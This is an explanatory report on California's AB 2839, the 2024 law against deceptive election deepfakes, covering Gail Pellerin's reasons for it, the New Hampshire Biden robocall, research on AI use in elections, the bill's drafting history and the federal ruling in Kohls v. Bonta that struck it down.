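# Gail Pellerin and AB 2839, California's 2024 Law on Deceptive Election Deepfakes

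## Who is Gail Pellerin, and why did she want a law on election deepfakes?

AB 2839 was a 2024 California law against deceptive election deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered digitally so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Gail Pellerin, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 17, 2024, seven weeks before a presidential election, and it took effect immediately. Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Two weeks after the signing, a federal judge blocked most of the law, and in August 2025 the judge held all of it unconstitutional in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

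Pellerin came to the subject through election administration. She started out as a journalist, worked for a time as a legislative staffer, and joined the Santa Cruz county clerk's office in 1993. The Office of Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's *Biography* lists her as the county's chief elections official from 1993 until she retired in December 2020. But according to the California Voter Foundation, she was election manager until 2004 and only then became clerk and registrar of voters. According to a profile in Lookout Santa Cruz, she dealt with a race that ended in a tie, tracked down people who might have forgotten to sign their mail ballots, and faced angry voters, some of whom were convinced that something was wrong with the count.

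Voters elected her to the Assembly in November 2022. Speaker Robert Rivas made her chair of the elections committee in July 2023, according to her office's announcement, *Assemblymember Pellerin Appointed Chair of the Assembly Elections Committee* (2023). AB 2839 therefore had its first hearing before a committee that she led. She still holds her seat as of December 5, 2026. Her term ends on December 7, according to Ballotpedia's *Gail Pellerin* page, which lists her as a candidate for re-election in 2026. The state has until December 11 to certify the November results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

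Pellerin has also written legislation on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. Her AB 1988 would require a company to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to the 988 suicide hotline after the user had credibly expressed being in crisis twice within 72 hours, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Didi Hirsch, a mental health provider, sponsored the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) cites cases of delusions, self-harm and suicide among chatbot users. The bill reached the Senate on May 21, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) tracker.

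### Pellerin's case for the bill

Pellerin saw lying to voters as an old problem. When she introduced AB 2839 in February 2024, she recalled an election in which people had left door hangers that listed the wrong polling place. She said generative AI made that type of damage "so much more sophisticated and easier to disseminate," as Larson reported in *AB 2839 to defend democracy from deceptive deepfakes*.

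In a fact sheet on the bill, Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's office announced California's "first-ever generative artificial intelligence (AI) election" and imagined three fakes that anyone could now make in a few clicks. They were a picture of a candidate accepting a bribe, a video of an elections official "caught on tape" admitting that the voting machines were not secure, and a robocall in the Governor's voice telling millions of Californians that their voting site had changed.

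A candidate would worry first about the fake bribe, but the robocall and the fake confession about voting machines are an election administrator's concerns, and they explain most of what was new in the bill. A robocall that sends people to the wrong polling place can keep them from voting without mentioning a candidate or changing anyone's opinion. In *Silicon Valley lawmaker targets AI political misinformation*, Pellerin described to San José Spotlight a voter who drives to the wrong place, learns that the right one is miles away, gives up and goes back to work. The fake confession is aimed at voters' belief in the result. Pellerin wrote that once voters know such fakes circulate, they "will not know what images, audio, or video they can trust," and their faith in elections drops.

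California's existing deepfake law, AB 730, which Assemblymember Marc Berman wrote in 2019, did not deal with either of these. It covered only manipulated media of candidates, and only the candidate could sue. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Elections noted in *AB 2839* (2024), their analysis for the bill's first hearing, that the law generally would not cover a deceptive advertisement about a ballot measure, or a message that undermined confidence in the voting process without showing a candidate. Pellerin also wanted to protect elections officials, elected officials, ballots, machines and voting sites, and to let officials and ordinary recipients sue.

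The gap was narrower than her fact sheet implied. The same staff pointed out that California already prohibited false information about when and where to vote, in any medium. That rule would seem to cover both the door hangers and the imagined robocall. AB 2839 offered a faster remedy against them, through a civil suit that had priority in court and could lead to an order to stop distribution while it still mattered.

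Her time limits also came from the election calendar. The ban was to start 120 days before an election, when voters are paying attention. For fakes about officials and equipment, it was to continue for 60 days after the election. A fake video of ballot tampering may do the most damage in that period, when a fake video of a bribe can no longer change votes but county staff are still counting and the winners have yet to take office. California counts slowly, and in 2026 the certification deadline fell 38 days after election day.

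The argument for banning deceptive election deepfakes rather than labeling them came from the bill's sponsor, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of the civic group California Common Cause. CITED told the committee that labels were too weak for the worst disinformation and that the state had to keep it from circulating at all. CITED's chair, Jonathan Mehta Stein, pointed to a Berkeley poll in which 84% of Californians said they were concerned about the risks deepfakes, misinformation and AI posed to the 2024 elections.

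Other people who knew election offices had similar fears. A background paper from the Senate Elections and Constitutional Amendments Committee, written for a joint hearing with its Assembly counterpart, described a map of false drop-box locations that well-meaning people pass on to their neighbors, and a clone of an official's voice giving instructions to poll workers. Liz Howard of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, included a deepfake of Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, in her slides for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, to show how a foreign government might mislead voters.

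The committee's staff asked why the bill regulated only digital deception if the harm lies in deceiving voters. They wrote that a convincing fake made without a computer would be just as dangerous. Pellerin's own door hangers were an example. The staff suggested that she consider whether the limit was necessary.

By the time the bill was signed, Pellerin's main argument was that the election was near. In the Office of Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's *Governor Signs AB 2839 into Law, Enacting Protections Against Deceptive Election-Related Deepfakes* (2024), she said that with fewer than 50 days until the election, there was "an urgent need to protect against misleading, digitally-altered content."

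### The New Hampshire robocall

Pellerin gave the committee four examples. Deepfake videos had circulated during elections in Bangladesh. In Slovakia, someone released a fake recording of a conversation about rigging the vote, and a media blackout made it hard to debunk. In the Republican presidential primary, Ron DeSantis's campaign had used AI images of Donald Trump and Anthony Fauci, and a committee backing DeSantis had run an ad with a deepfake of Trump, both without a disclaimer. The fourth example was a robocall in New Hampshire, which she told CalMatters was proof that AI threatens public trust and can discourage people from voting.

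On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in a voice like Joe Biden's, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the federal regulator of telephone and broadcasting. The message dismissed Republican efforts to draw Democrats into the Republican primary as "a bunch of malarkey," a favorite Biden word. It urged listeners to "save your vote for the November election," although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. It also said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Trump.

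Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of experience, had written the script. An acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, turned it into audio with commercial voice software for $150. Kramer then hired a calling firm, which placed 9,581 calls in one evening. He had the calls display the phone number of a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run the write-in campaign for Biden, and later said he had chosen the number deliberately.

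The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, and Lingo Telecom, the company that had transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, half for voter suppression and half for impersonating a candidate, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*. Kramer testified that he had meant to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. They also argued that the message never named Biden and that Biden was not a declared candidate. On November 21, 2025, a federal judge entered a default judgment against Kramer in a civil suit and ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. Kramer told reporters that he would pay neither the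 judgment nor the FCC fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The episode is mixed evidence for a deepfake law. It shows how little a convincing fake of a president costs, and the acquittal suggests that election statutes can fit such a case badly. But Kramer was penalized under laws that do not specifically address deepfakes. The FCC fined him for the false caller ID. According to the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, the civil judgment rested on the Voting Rights Act of 1965, a federal telephone statute and two state laws on political messages, and it permanently bars him from making such calls anywhere in the country. Biden won the primary as a write-in, but that does not show whether the calls reduced turnout.

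### Was 2024 an "AI election"?

Pellerin's office had written of an "expected onslaught." It did not come, at least in the form that the fact sheet described.

The best-known study of the question is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide that year. Half were not deceptive, according to the summary that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or someone good with Photoshop. The cost never exceeded a few hundred dollars, Reason reported. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the demand for misinformation matters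 more than the supply.

*WIRED* could list only the cases that somebody had noticed, and a count of cases doesn't measure how many people saw each one. The cost comparison also weakens Pellerin's argument less than it might seem to, because she had said from the start that the tricks were old and that AI made them easier. The magician in the Biden case said that the audio took him 20 minutes and $1. Finding a good Biden impressionist on a Saturday morning would be harder, even if one charged only a few hundred dollars.

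Still, hardly anyone used AI this way. In a review after the election, PolitiFact observed that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the two big false stories of the final weeks, the pet-eating claims and the falsehoods about federal hurricane relief. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) likewise describes the use of AI to fake events in the 2024 elections as limited compared with what researchers had expected, though with several important exceptions. AB 2839 was not the reason, since most of it was in force for only two weeks.

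In *Synthetic Politics* (2025), Chen, Ye and colleagues estimated that roughly 12% of the images in X posts about the 2024 presidential election were AI-made, including jokes and obvious fantasy as well as deception. The most useful figures on how much of this material is harmful, and how widely it is seen, come from Canada. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues ran a detector over 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. They counted any AI-generated image as a deepfake, and found that 5.9% of the images were deepfakes. About half of those were benign or had no political content. On X, deepfakes drew 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%.

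The exception that matters for Pellerin is realistic fabrications that could pass for news photographs. They were rare but drew more views than most other political categories. The study looked only at images on public platforms, so it would not have included a robocall.

Newer American data show AI becoming a routine campaign tool. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator between 2023 and 2025. Their detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated, with a clear rise from 2024 to 2025 in state legislative and US House races. The image figure may be unreliable. When the researchers tested their image detector on 340 pictures, half of them real, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real ones, or 5.2%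 of the whole set. At that rate, it could flag 6.1% of images even if none were made with AI. The text detector has done better in independent tests.

Almost nobody disclosed their use of AI. The researchers found no label on any of the 505 X posts with a flagged image. Candidates in states with deepfake laws did not use less AI overall than candidates elsewhere, although those running for federal office used slightly less. This is weak evidence against the laws, since most of them cover only deceptive material and the study counts all AI use, including a chatbot's edits to a campaign biography. The study also cites a Wesleyan Media Project figure of nearly $80 million for broadcasting AI advertisements in the 2026 election cycle.

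Pellerin's forecast about trust has held up better than her forecast about the volume of deepfakes. Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed earlier research and report that deepfakes are more likely to wear down confidence in elections and the media generally than to change how voters see any one candidate. Pellerin told the committee something similar in 2024. Counting posts and views will tend not to capture this harm.

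She was also right about what forgers would fake. In late October 2024 a video spread of someone destroying ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and the county's elections board declared it fake. Days later three US intelligence agencies blamed Russian trolls for another fake video, which claimed that Arizona was changing its voter rolls to favor Harris, according to HeySoCal's *Experts express caution over post-election AI deepfakes* (2024). Both videos attacked the running of the election, which a county clerk would worry about. But someone can fake a video of ballots being torn up with only a camera and some printed paper, and a law confined to digital fakery would not cover a video made that way.

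## What did AB 2839 prohibit, and how did it become law?

AB 2839 banned certain digital fakes about candidates, officials and voting equipment in the months around a California election. The final text, *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to any "person, committee, or other entity," so it covered private citizens with social media accounts as well as campaigns.

The fake had to be part of an advertisement or "other election communication." An advertisement was a public message authorized or paid for to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure. "Other election communication" covered any other public communication about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or not voting, or the vote count, whether by broadcast, phone, text, print or internet. It could include an unpaid post that didn't tell people how to vote.

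The message also had to contain "materially deceptive content." This meant audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified digitally, so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record." Small edits, such as brightening a photo or removing background noise, did not count.

The distributor had to act knowingly and with malice. The statute defined malice as knowing that the content was false or showing reckless disregard for the truth, rather than as ill will. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) likens this to the test in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 Supreme Court decision that limits libel suits by public officials. That test protects reporters who make honest mistakes but does little for satirists, because they know that the candidate never said the words.

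Finally, the fake had to depict one of four subjects and be "reasonably likely" to cause a particular harm.

| Subject of the fake | Likely harm | When the ban applied |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate, shown doing or saying something they did not | Damage to a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | 120 days before an election |
| An elections official, from the Secretary of State to a temporary poll worker, shown doing or saying something about a California election that they did not | False doubt about the outcome of a contest | 120 days before to 60 days after |
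| An elected official, shown doing or saying something about a California election that they did not | Either of the harms above | 120 days before an election |
| A voting machine, ballot, voting site or other election property, shown in a materially false way | False doubt about the outcome of a contest | 120 days before to 60 days after |

The law's list of harms did not include keeping people from voting, so it fit poorly with one of Pellerin's own examples, a fake robocall from the Governor about a moved polling place. A plaintiff would have had to show that the call was likely to hurt a candidate or make people doubt the election result.

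The time limits also narrowed the law less than they appear to. Senate staff pointed out that in places with frequent elections, campaigns and media companies might have to monitor content almost constantly. In 2026, with a primary on June 2 and a general election on November 3, the ban on fakes about elections officials and equipment would have run continuously from February 2 to January 2, 2027.

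### Lawsuits, exemptions and the satire label

Anyone who saw or heard the fake could sue, as could elections officials and the candidates and committees taking part in the election. Plaintiffs did not have to appear in the fake or show a personal injury. They could ask for damages or for an order to stop the distribution, and courts had to give requests for such orders priority. The law set no fine or criminal penalty.

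Plaintiffs had to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. When a plaintiff sought an order to stop distribution, only a winning plaintiff would recover legal fees from the other side. In a suit for damages, whichever side won would recover its fees.

Candidates could publish fakes of themselves with the label "This video has been manipulated" (or "image" or "audio"). Broadcasters could show a fake in news coverage or commentary, and newspapers and magazines could publish one, if they made clear that it was not real. A station that ran a fake in a paid ad was exempt if federal law required it to air the ad or barred it from making changes. It was also exempt if its own rules were consistent with AB 2839's and it had given them to the buyer. Stations and websites owed no damages for fakes they had not created. The law imposed no liability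 at all on an "interactive computer service," a term from Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a label reading "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." The label had to be easy to read, at least as large as any other text in the video, and on screen throughout. In an audio clip, a speaker had to read the label aloud at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in a longer recording. Removing the label, or knowingly republishing the satire without it, was also a violation.

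AB 730, the 2019 law on fakes of candidates, was much narrower than AB 2839. It applied only in the 60 days before an election and required an intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. AB 2839 did not require that intent and instead based liability on the fake's likely effect. Under AB 730, satire needed no label, and anyone could make a fake lawful by labeling it as manipulated. Under AB 2839, only satirists and candidates depicting themselves could make a fake lawful this way. A label from anyone else might still have helped by persuading a court that no reasonable viewer would be fooled.

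### The bill before the Harris video

AB 2839 predates the Harris parody video by five months, although the court and much of the press later presented the bill as a response to it. In February 2024, Johnson (2024) reported for CalMatters that Pellerin would soon propose a ban on deceptive election deepfakes. Pellerin introduced the bill with Berman on February 15.

The first version of AB 2839 did not list the internet among the ways of distributing a banned message. The fact sheet from Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's office listed mailers, television, robocalls, text messages and radio. According to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024), CITED, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that the bill would stop the most harmful "offline deepfakes." Berman's AB 2655 dealt with online platforms.

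CITED argued that the existing law set too high a burden of proof, and it promised "deepfake-free campaigning close to Election Day." The Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan legal group, said in *CLC Support for AB 2839 (Pellerin), Relating to Elections* (2024) that the bill would give voters important protections against disinformation in campaign ads. It later praised the bill's fast route to a court order and called its approach narrowly tailored and consistent with the First Amendment. Other supporters included the League of Women Voters of California, unions, the election security group Verified Voting, and Attorney General Rob Bonta, whom Kohls later sued.

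The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, made the main argument against the bill at the first hearing. It said the bill burdened websites and newspapers that had no part in making a fake, whether or not they knew about the manipulation. EFF argued that the First Amendment requires the law to treat creators and republishers differently. It cited a federal appeals court decision that struck down a Maryland law requiring disclosures from online platforms that ran political ads.

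The committee's staff expected a constitutional challenge to depend on whether the bill was narrowly tailored. They also thought the limits that might save the bill in court could make it less effective against deceptive messages.

The committee approved the bill 6 to 1 on April 10. The full Assembly passed it 59 to 4 on May 22, according to the bill tracker Plural Policy (2024).

On June 24, Pellerin narrowed the bill considerably. Earlier drafts had presumed that anyone who distributed an intentionally manipulated file knew about the falsehood or was reckless about it, and the distributor had to rebut that presumption. Pellerin removed it and added requirements of malice and likely harm. These changes answered part of EFF's complaint by making unwitting republishers much safer, but EFF still opposed the bill.

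Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that the narrower bill was "arguably narrowly tailored" because it covered only knowing or reckless falsehoods at key points in the election cycle. The committee approved it 10 to 1 on July 2.

The Motion Picture Association, the Streaming Innovation Alliance and the satellite companies DirecTV and Dish also opposed the bill at the July hearing. The California Broadcasters Association supported it. By then, the bill exempted any station that ran a fake in a paid ad.

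### The video and the August amendments

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who publishes political satire on YouTube and X as "Mr Reagan," posted the Harris parody video. The imitation Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and says that anyone who criticizes her is both sexist and racist. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that he labeled the video as parody.

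Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted the video. Newsom denounced the video on X and promised to outlaw others like it. Musk replied that "parody is legal in America," citing an invented professor with a rude name.

Kohls's lawyers say that the Legislature then removed AB 2839's exemption for satire "in coordination with Newsom's office" and required a label instead. The bill's drafts confirm that the exemption was removed. The version current when the video appeared, the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB2839* (2024), exempted satire and parody outright, as every earlier version had.

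The next version did too, on August 15, almost three weeks after the video. The Senate Appropriations Committee responded to the industry's objections by extending the protections for broadcasters to streaming services and exempting stations from damages for fakes they had not made, although it attached conditions to the exemption for paid ads. DirecTV and Dish dropped off the list of opponents, but the Motion Picture Association and the Streaming Innovation Alliance remained.

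On August 23, Senate floor amendments replaced the bill's exemption for satire with a requirement to label it, and extended the ban to content distributed online. Before the amendments, the bill probably would not have covered the Harris parody video, both because it was satire and because it circulated online, but afterward neither reason was enough to exclude it.

The timing fits the lawyers' account, but the evidence for Newsom's role is circumstantial. The late August floor analyses describe the amendments but do not identify who requested them. Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 2655, which dealt directly with platforms such as X and kept its exemption for satire and parody, according to Plural Policy. That is evidence against the idea that he wanted to end special treatment for satire.

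The same amendments included two concessions to EFF, the exemption for interactive computer services and the protection from damages for websites that had not created the fake. But they also added the rule against republishing satire without its label, which applied even to users who had not created it. EFF remained opposed, and between August 26 and 27 six more groups joined the list of opponents, including the Authors Guild, the American Booksellers Association and the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund.

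The First Amendment Coalition, a free speech group, objected that judges could stop speech that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, without finding it defamatory, and warned that this would draw courts into political disputes. It also opposed letting any recipient sue, because this could fill the courts with cases from people with no personal stake, as the Assembly Committee on Elections reported. That right was still in the bill when it was signed. A later bill sought to narrow it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

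No policy committee held a hearing on the August 23 changes. The Senate Judiciary staff had based their favorable view of the bill's constitutionality on an earlier version, which exempted satire and did not list internet distribution. The amendments also added an urgency clause, which required a two-thirds vote in each house and allowed the law to take effect before the November election. The Senate passed the bill on August 29 with 32 votes in favor and five or six against (official records differ). The Assembly agreed to the changes the next day, 63 to 8.

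Newsom signed AB 2839 on September 17 with two related bills. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content during set periods and to give users a way to report it. AB 2355, by Assemblymember Wendy Carrillo, required political committees to disclose when AI had generated or substantially altered their ads. *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) presented the package as a defense of election integrity and did not mention the Harris parody video. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, however, Newsom called the video illegal under the new laws. Kohls's lawyers filed suit minutes after the signing.

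### Did the law ban the Harris parody video?

If a California voter had watched the video in late September 2024 and sued Kohls, much of the case would have been easy to prove. The video was a public communication about a candidate, distributed online. Kohls had used AI to make Harris appear to say things she had not said. He knew the words were fake, which was enough to show malice.

Kohls posted the video within the 120-day window before the November 5 election, which opened on July 8. But the law took effect only on September 17, and its text does not make clear whether leaving an old video online counts as distributing it. Reposting the video after the signing would have removed that doubt.

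The voter would then have had to show that a reasonable person would mistake the video for an authentic recording. No real candidate would call herself a diversity hire in her own advertisement, and Kohls had labeled the video a parody in its title. But a copy could circulate without that title, and some people might hear only a few seconds of a familiar voice. The statute did not specify whether a court should judge the video alone or together with its title and the account that posted it.

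The likely harm is also uncertain, because a court would have had to predict whether the video would damage Harris's reputation or her electoral chances. The statute did not require the damage to come from people believing the fake, and satire can hurt a politician's reputation through ridicule even when everyone knows it is a joke.

If the court found that the video would fool a reasonable person and was likely to do harm, Kohls would have needed the satire label. His own parody notice would have been enough only if it used the required words at the required size for the whole video, and his lawyers say a label that size would not fit on his videos. If the video would not fool a reasonable person, he needed no label. He would have had to guess which view a court would take, and a wrong guess could have left him paying the other side's legal fees. According to the institute, California's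 lawyers later could not say whether the video violated the law.

Musk would have faced many of the same questions if he had reposted the video after the signing. AB 2839 exempted X as a platform, but it banned X's users from knowingly republishing satire without the label. He might have had a federal defense under Section 230, which protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them.

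## Why did a federal judge block the law and then strike it down?

Kohls sued Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber on the day Newsom signed AB 2839. His complaint described the suit as a defense of "all Americans' right to satirize politicians," according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The case went to Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento.

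Two more plaintiffs joined later, both represented by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group. One was The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site with the slogan "Fake news you can trust." The other was Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer and blogger who had wanted to repost Kohls's videos but held back because of the law, according to the group's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025).

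Both sides agreed that AB 2839 had to pass at least strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its subject. The government must prove that such a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws pass this test, but California's lawyers argued that AB 2839 did.

### The October 2024 injunction

Kohls asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while a case continues. To get one, he had to show, among other things, that he would probably win. Mendez granted it without a hearing on October 2, 2024. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024).

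Mendez accepted that California had a strong interest in fair elections, but he thought the state had less restrictive ways to protect them. People could answer a fake with the truth, and its victims could sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.

Kohls brought a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid as written and not only as applied to the person suing. In a free speech case, the challenger must usually show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Mendez found that Kohls was likely to show this. He also found that the satire label, which would have filled the screen on Kohls's video, was compelled speech, a message the government forces people to express when they would rather leave it out.

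Some of this reasoning was weak. Mendez suggested that the law could punish someone for posting AI-generated estimates of voter turnout, but it applied only to fakes that depicted candidates, officials or election property. He also cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* for the principle that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. That principle applies better to fakes about voting machines than to fakes about candidates, because the same decision lets officials sue over deliberate lies about themselves. Neither argument appears in his final ruling.

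Mendez left one provision in force, the spoken label for audio recordings. Neither side had specifically raised it, and he considered it reasonable on its face. It is hard to see what anyone could still enforce, since the label was a condition for avoiding the ban he had just blocked.

### Content, viewpoint and speaker

Both sides then asked for summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, available when no important fact is in dispute. Mendez held a hearing on August 5, 2025, and ruled for the plaintiffs on August 29 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

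The judge first considered how the law singled out speech. The state conceded that the law applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and voting equipment. The law also set easier terms for candidates and broadcasters than for people like Kohls.

The most serious charge was that the law discriminated by viewpoint. It punished fakes that would hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in a result, but allowed fakes that made a candidate or an election look good. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that someone could post a meme with a fake picture of Donald Trump praying, but not one of Kamala Harris in a communist uniform.

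California defended the same choices as restraint. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) argued that the law covered only the fakes most likely to damage an election, since voters care about what a candidate personally says and does and tend to believe officials about voting.

Defamation law also punishes only harmful falsehoods, so the state's position is not unreasonable. The plaintiffs drew their answer from *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), in which the Supreme Court explained that a government may ban libel but may not ban only the libel that criticizes the government. In 2023, a federal appeals court applied that principle to a North Carolina law against false "derogatory reports" about candidates, and Mendez cited that case.

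AB 2839 may have been less one-sided than Mendez thought. The test was whether a fake was likely to harm "a candidate," not necessarily the one shown, so an invented endorsement that flattered one candidate could be illegal because it hurt a rival. But this reading also makes the law harder to apply, since almost anything that helps one candidate hurts another.

The viewpoint finding also decided the facial challenge. California argued that under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, Mendez had to weigh all the law's lawful uses against its unlawful ones. Its lawyers listed defamatory fakes, fakes from foreign governments and calls like the one in New Hampshire. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, supported the state and warned in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* that nobody had ever enforced AB 2839,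 so the judge would be striking it down on the basis of hypothetical cases.

Relying on *Iancu v. Brunetti*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision, Mendez replied that lawful uses cannot save a law that discriminates by viewpoint. He added that the unlawful uses would "regularly outweigh" the lawful ones, but he did not go through them. Much of the ruling therefore depends on the viewpoint finding. A court that disagreed with that finding would have to weigh the lawful uses against the unlawful ones, which Mendez largely did not do.

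### Defamation, fraud and *United States v. Alvarez*

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. The defendant had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The justices concluded that a lie does not lose First Amendment protection simply because it is false. But they recognized that governments can punish some lies that cause a legal harm or bring the liar a material gain, as in defamation, fraud, perjury and the impersonation of officials.

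California argued that many election deepfakes belong with these exceptions. Its lawyers wrote that a fake is a fraud on voters when it tricks them into voting for someone, and that a candidate who spreads one gains votes. They also pointed out that AB 2839 required the same malice that public figures must prove in a defamation case.

Mendez found the law much broader than defamation or fraud. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely," and the harm could be to a candidate's "electoral prospects" rather than to anyone's reputation. Above all, he objected that any recipient could sue, which in his view let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar."

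The judge's answer is persuasive on fakes of candidates, since a voter who had lost nothing could have taken a satirist to court. It is weaker on fakes of officials. EPIC compared that part of the law to bans on impersonating government officers, which the justices in *Alvarez* had treated as valid. A fake video of a county registrar confessing to a rigged count similarly uses the registrar's authority to make a lie believable.

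Mendez answered the impersonation argument only by writing that EPIC had conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly." But EPIC had said this when comparing the law to suits over the unauthorized use of a person's name or likeness, not to the impersonation statute. He could have answered that the federal appeals court that upheld the impersonation statute in 2014 read into it a requirement of intent to defraud, which AB 2839 lacked.

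### The experts and the alternatives

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating election deepfakes. He cited the New Hampshire robocall and the evidence of the state's expert, R. Michael Alvarez, who has no connection with the *Alvarez* case. According to the state's summary of his evidence, deepfakes can confuse voters, reduce their trust in elections and discourage them from voting. Alvarez also described deepfakes as "sticky," meaning they still affect people who know they are fake. Because they spread through private groups and encrypted messages, the government often cannot see them in time to respond.

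The plaintiffs' expert was John Ayers, a UC San Diego researcher who studies online misinformation, particularly about health. In *Declaration of John W. Ayers*, he objected that Alvarez had cited only three studies of the effects of deepfakes, all experiments in artificial settings. In one, a fake video of a Dutch Christian politician joking about the crucifixion only modestly affected viewers' opinions of the politician. According to Ayers, the deepfake in the second study did not deceive participants, and the third study found deepfakes no more persuasive or deceptive than traditional media.

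Alvarez himself had written that the research "is limited," as the plaintiffs' lawyers noted in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Response in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). But he also described harm beyond deception, since a fake can leave many people unsure what to believe even if it fools few of them.

Ayers recommended counter-speech, or answering false speech with more speech. His main example was Community Notes, a feature on X that lets users add corrections to posts. A note appears once enough contributors with different perspectives find it helpful. Ayers cited a study of about 285,000 notes in which a note roughly halved a post's reposts and made its author 80% more likely to delete it. Another study found that 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccination were entirely accurate. He also recommended Grok, X's AI assistant, which users can ask about a suspicious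 post.

This is good evidence that corrections help on X, but weak evidence that they would help with robocalls, text messages or mailers, which AB 2839 also covered and which have no place for a note. A drop in reposts also doesn't show how many people saw a fake before the correction appeared. EPIC emphasized this timing problem, pointing out that Justice Louis Brandeis, in a 1927 opinion, preferred more speech to enforced silence only "if there be time" to expose the falsehood.

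Mendez used Alvarez's evidence to establish the danger and Ayers's to show a milder remedy existed. He concluded that California had offered "no substantial evidence" that the alternatives would fail. That was harsh, since Alvarez had addressed this point, and judges are not supposed to choose between competing experts at summary judgment. But California had the burden of proof, and it had told Mendez that no important fact was in dispute.

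Several of his alternatives also did not depend on the experts. Besides the existing grounds for a lawsuit, he suggested that California could:

- ban only false statements about matters such as the time, place or manner of voting;
- punish only false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters;
- let only candidates who had suffered harm sue; or
- pay for public education about AI.

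The first suggestion would add little, since California already had such a ban. The state's lawyers had also argued that defamation law cannot deal with a fake that damages trust in an election rather than a person's reputation. Mendez did not answer that argument directly. A fake video of someone destroying ballots could damage trust in an election without defaming anyone, misstating a polling place or stopping anyone from voting.

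### The satire label

California argued that most satire needed no label because a reasonable person would recognize it, as with a video of Trump as Superman. For borderline cases, the state said, the label was an extra protection, and it had to be on the video itself because reposts can leave out the original title. Musk's repost of the Harris video did not mention that it was a parody. The state asked Mendez to apply the more lenient test that courts use for campaign finance disclosure rules.

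Mendez applied strict scrutiny instead. He noted that ordinary people had taken the plaintiffs' jokes for real, so satirists would feel compelled to use the label to avoid a lawsuit. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." In the Bee's mock advertisement, for example, a fake Governor Newsom assures viewers that they are hearing a "100% real message" made without AI, and a label would spoil the joke before he finished.

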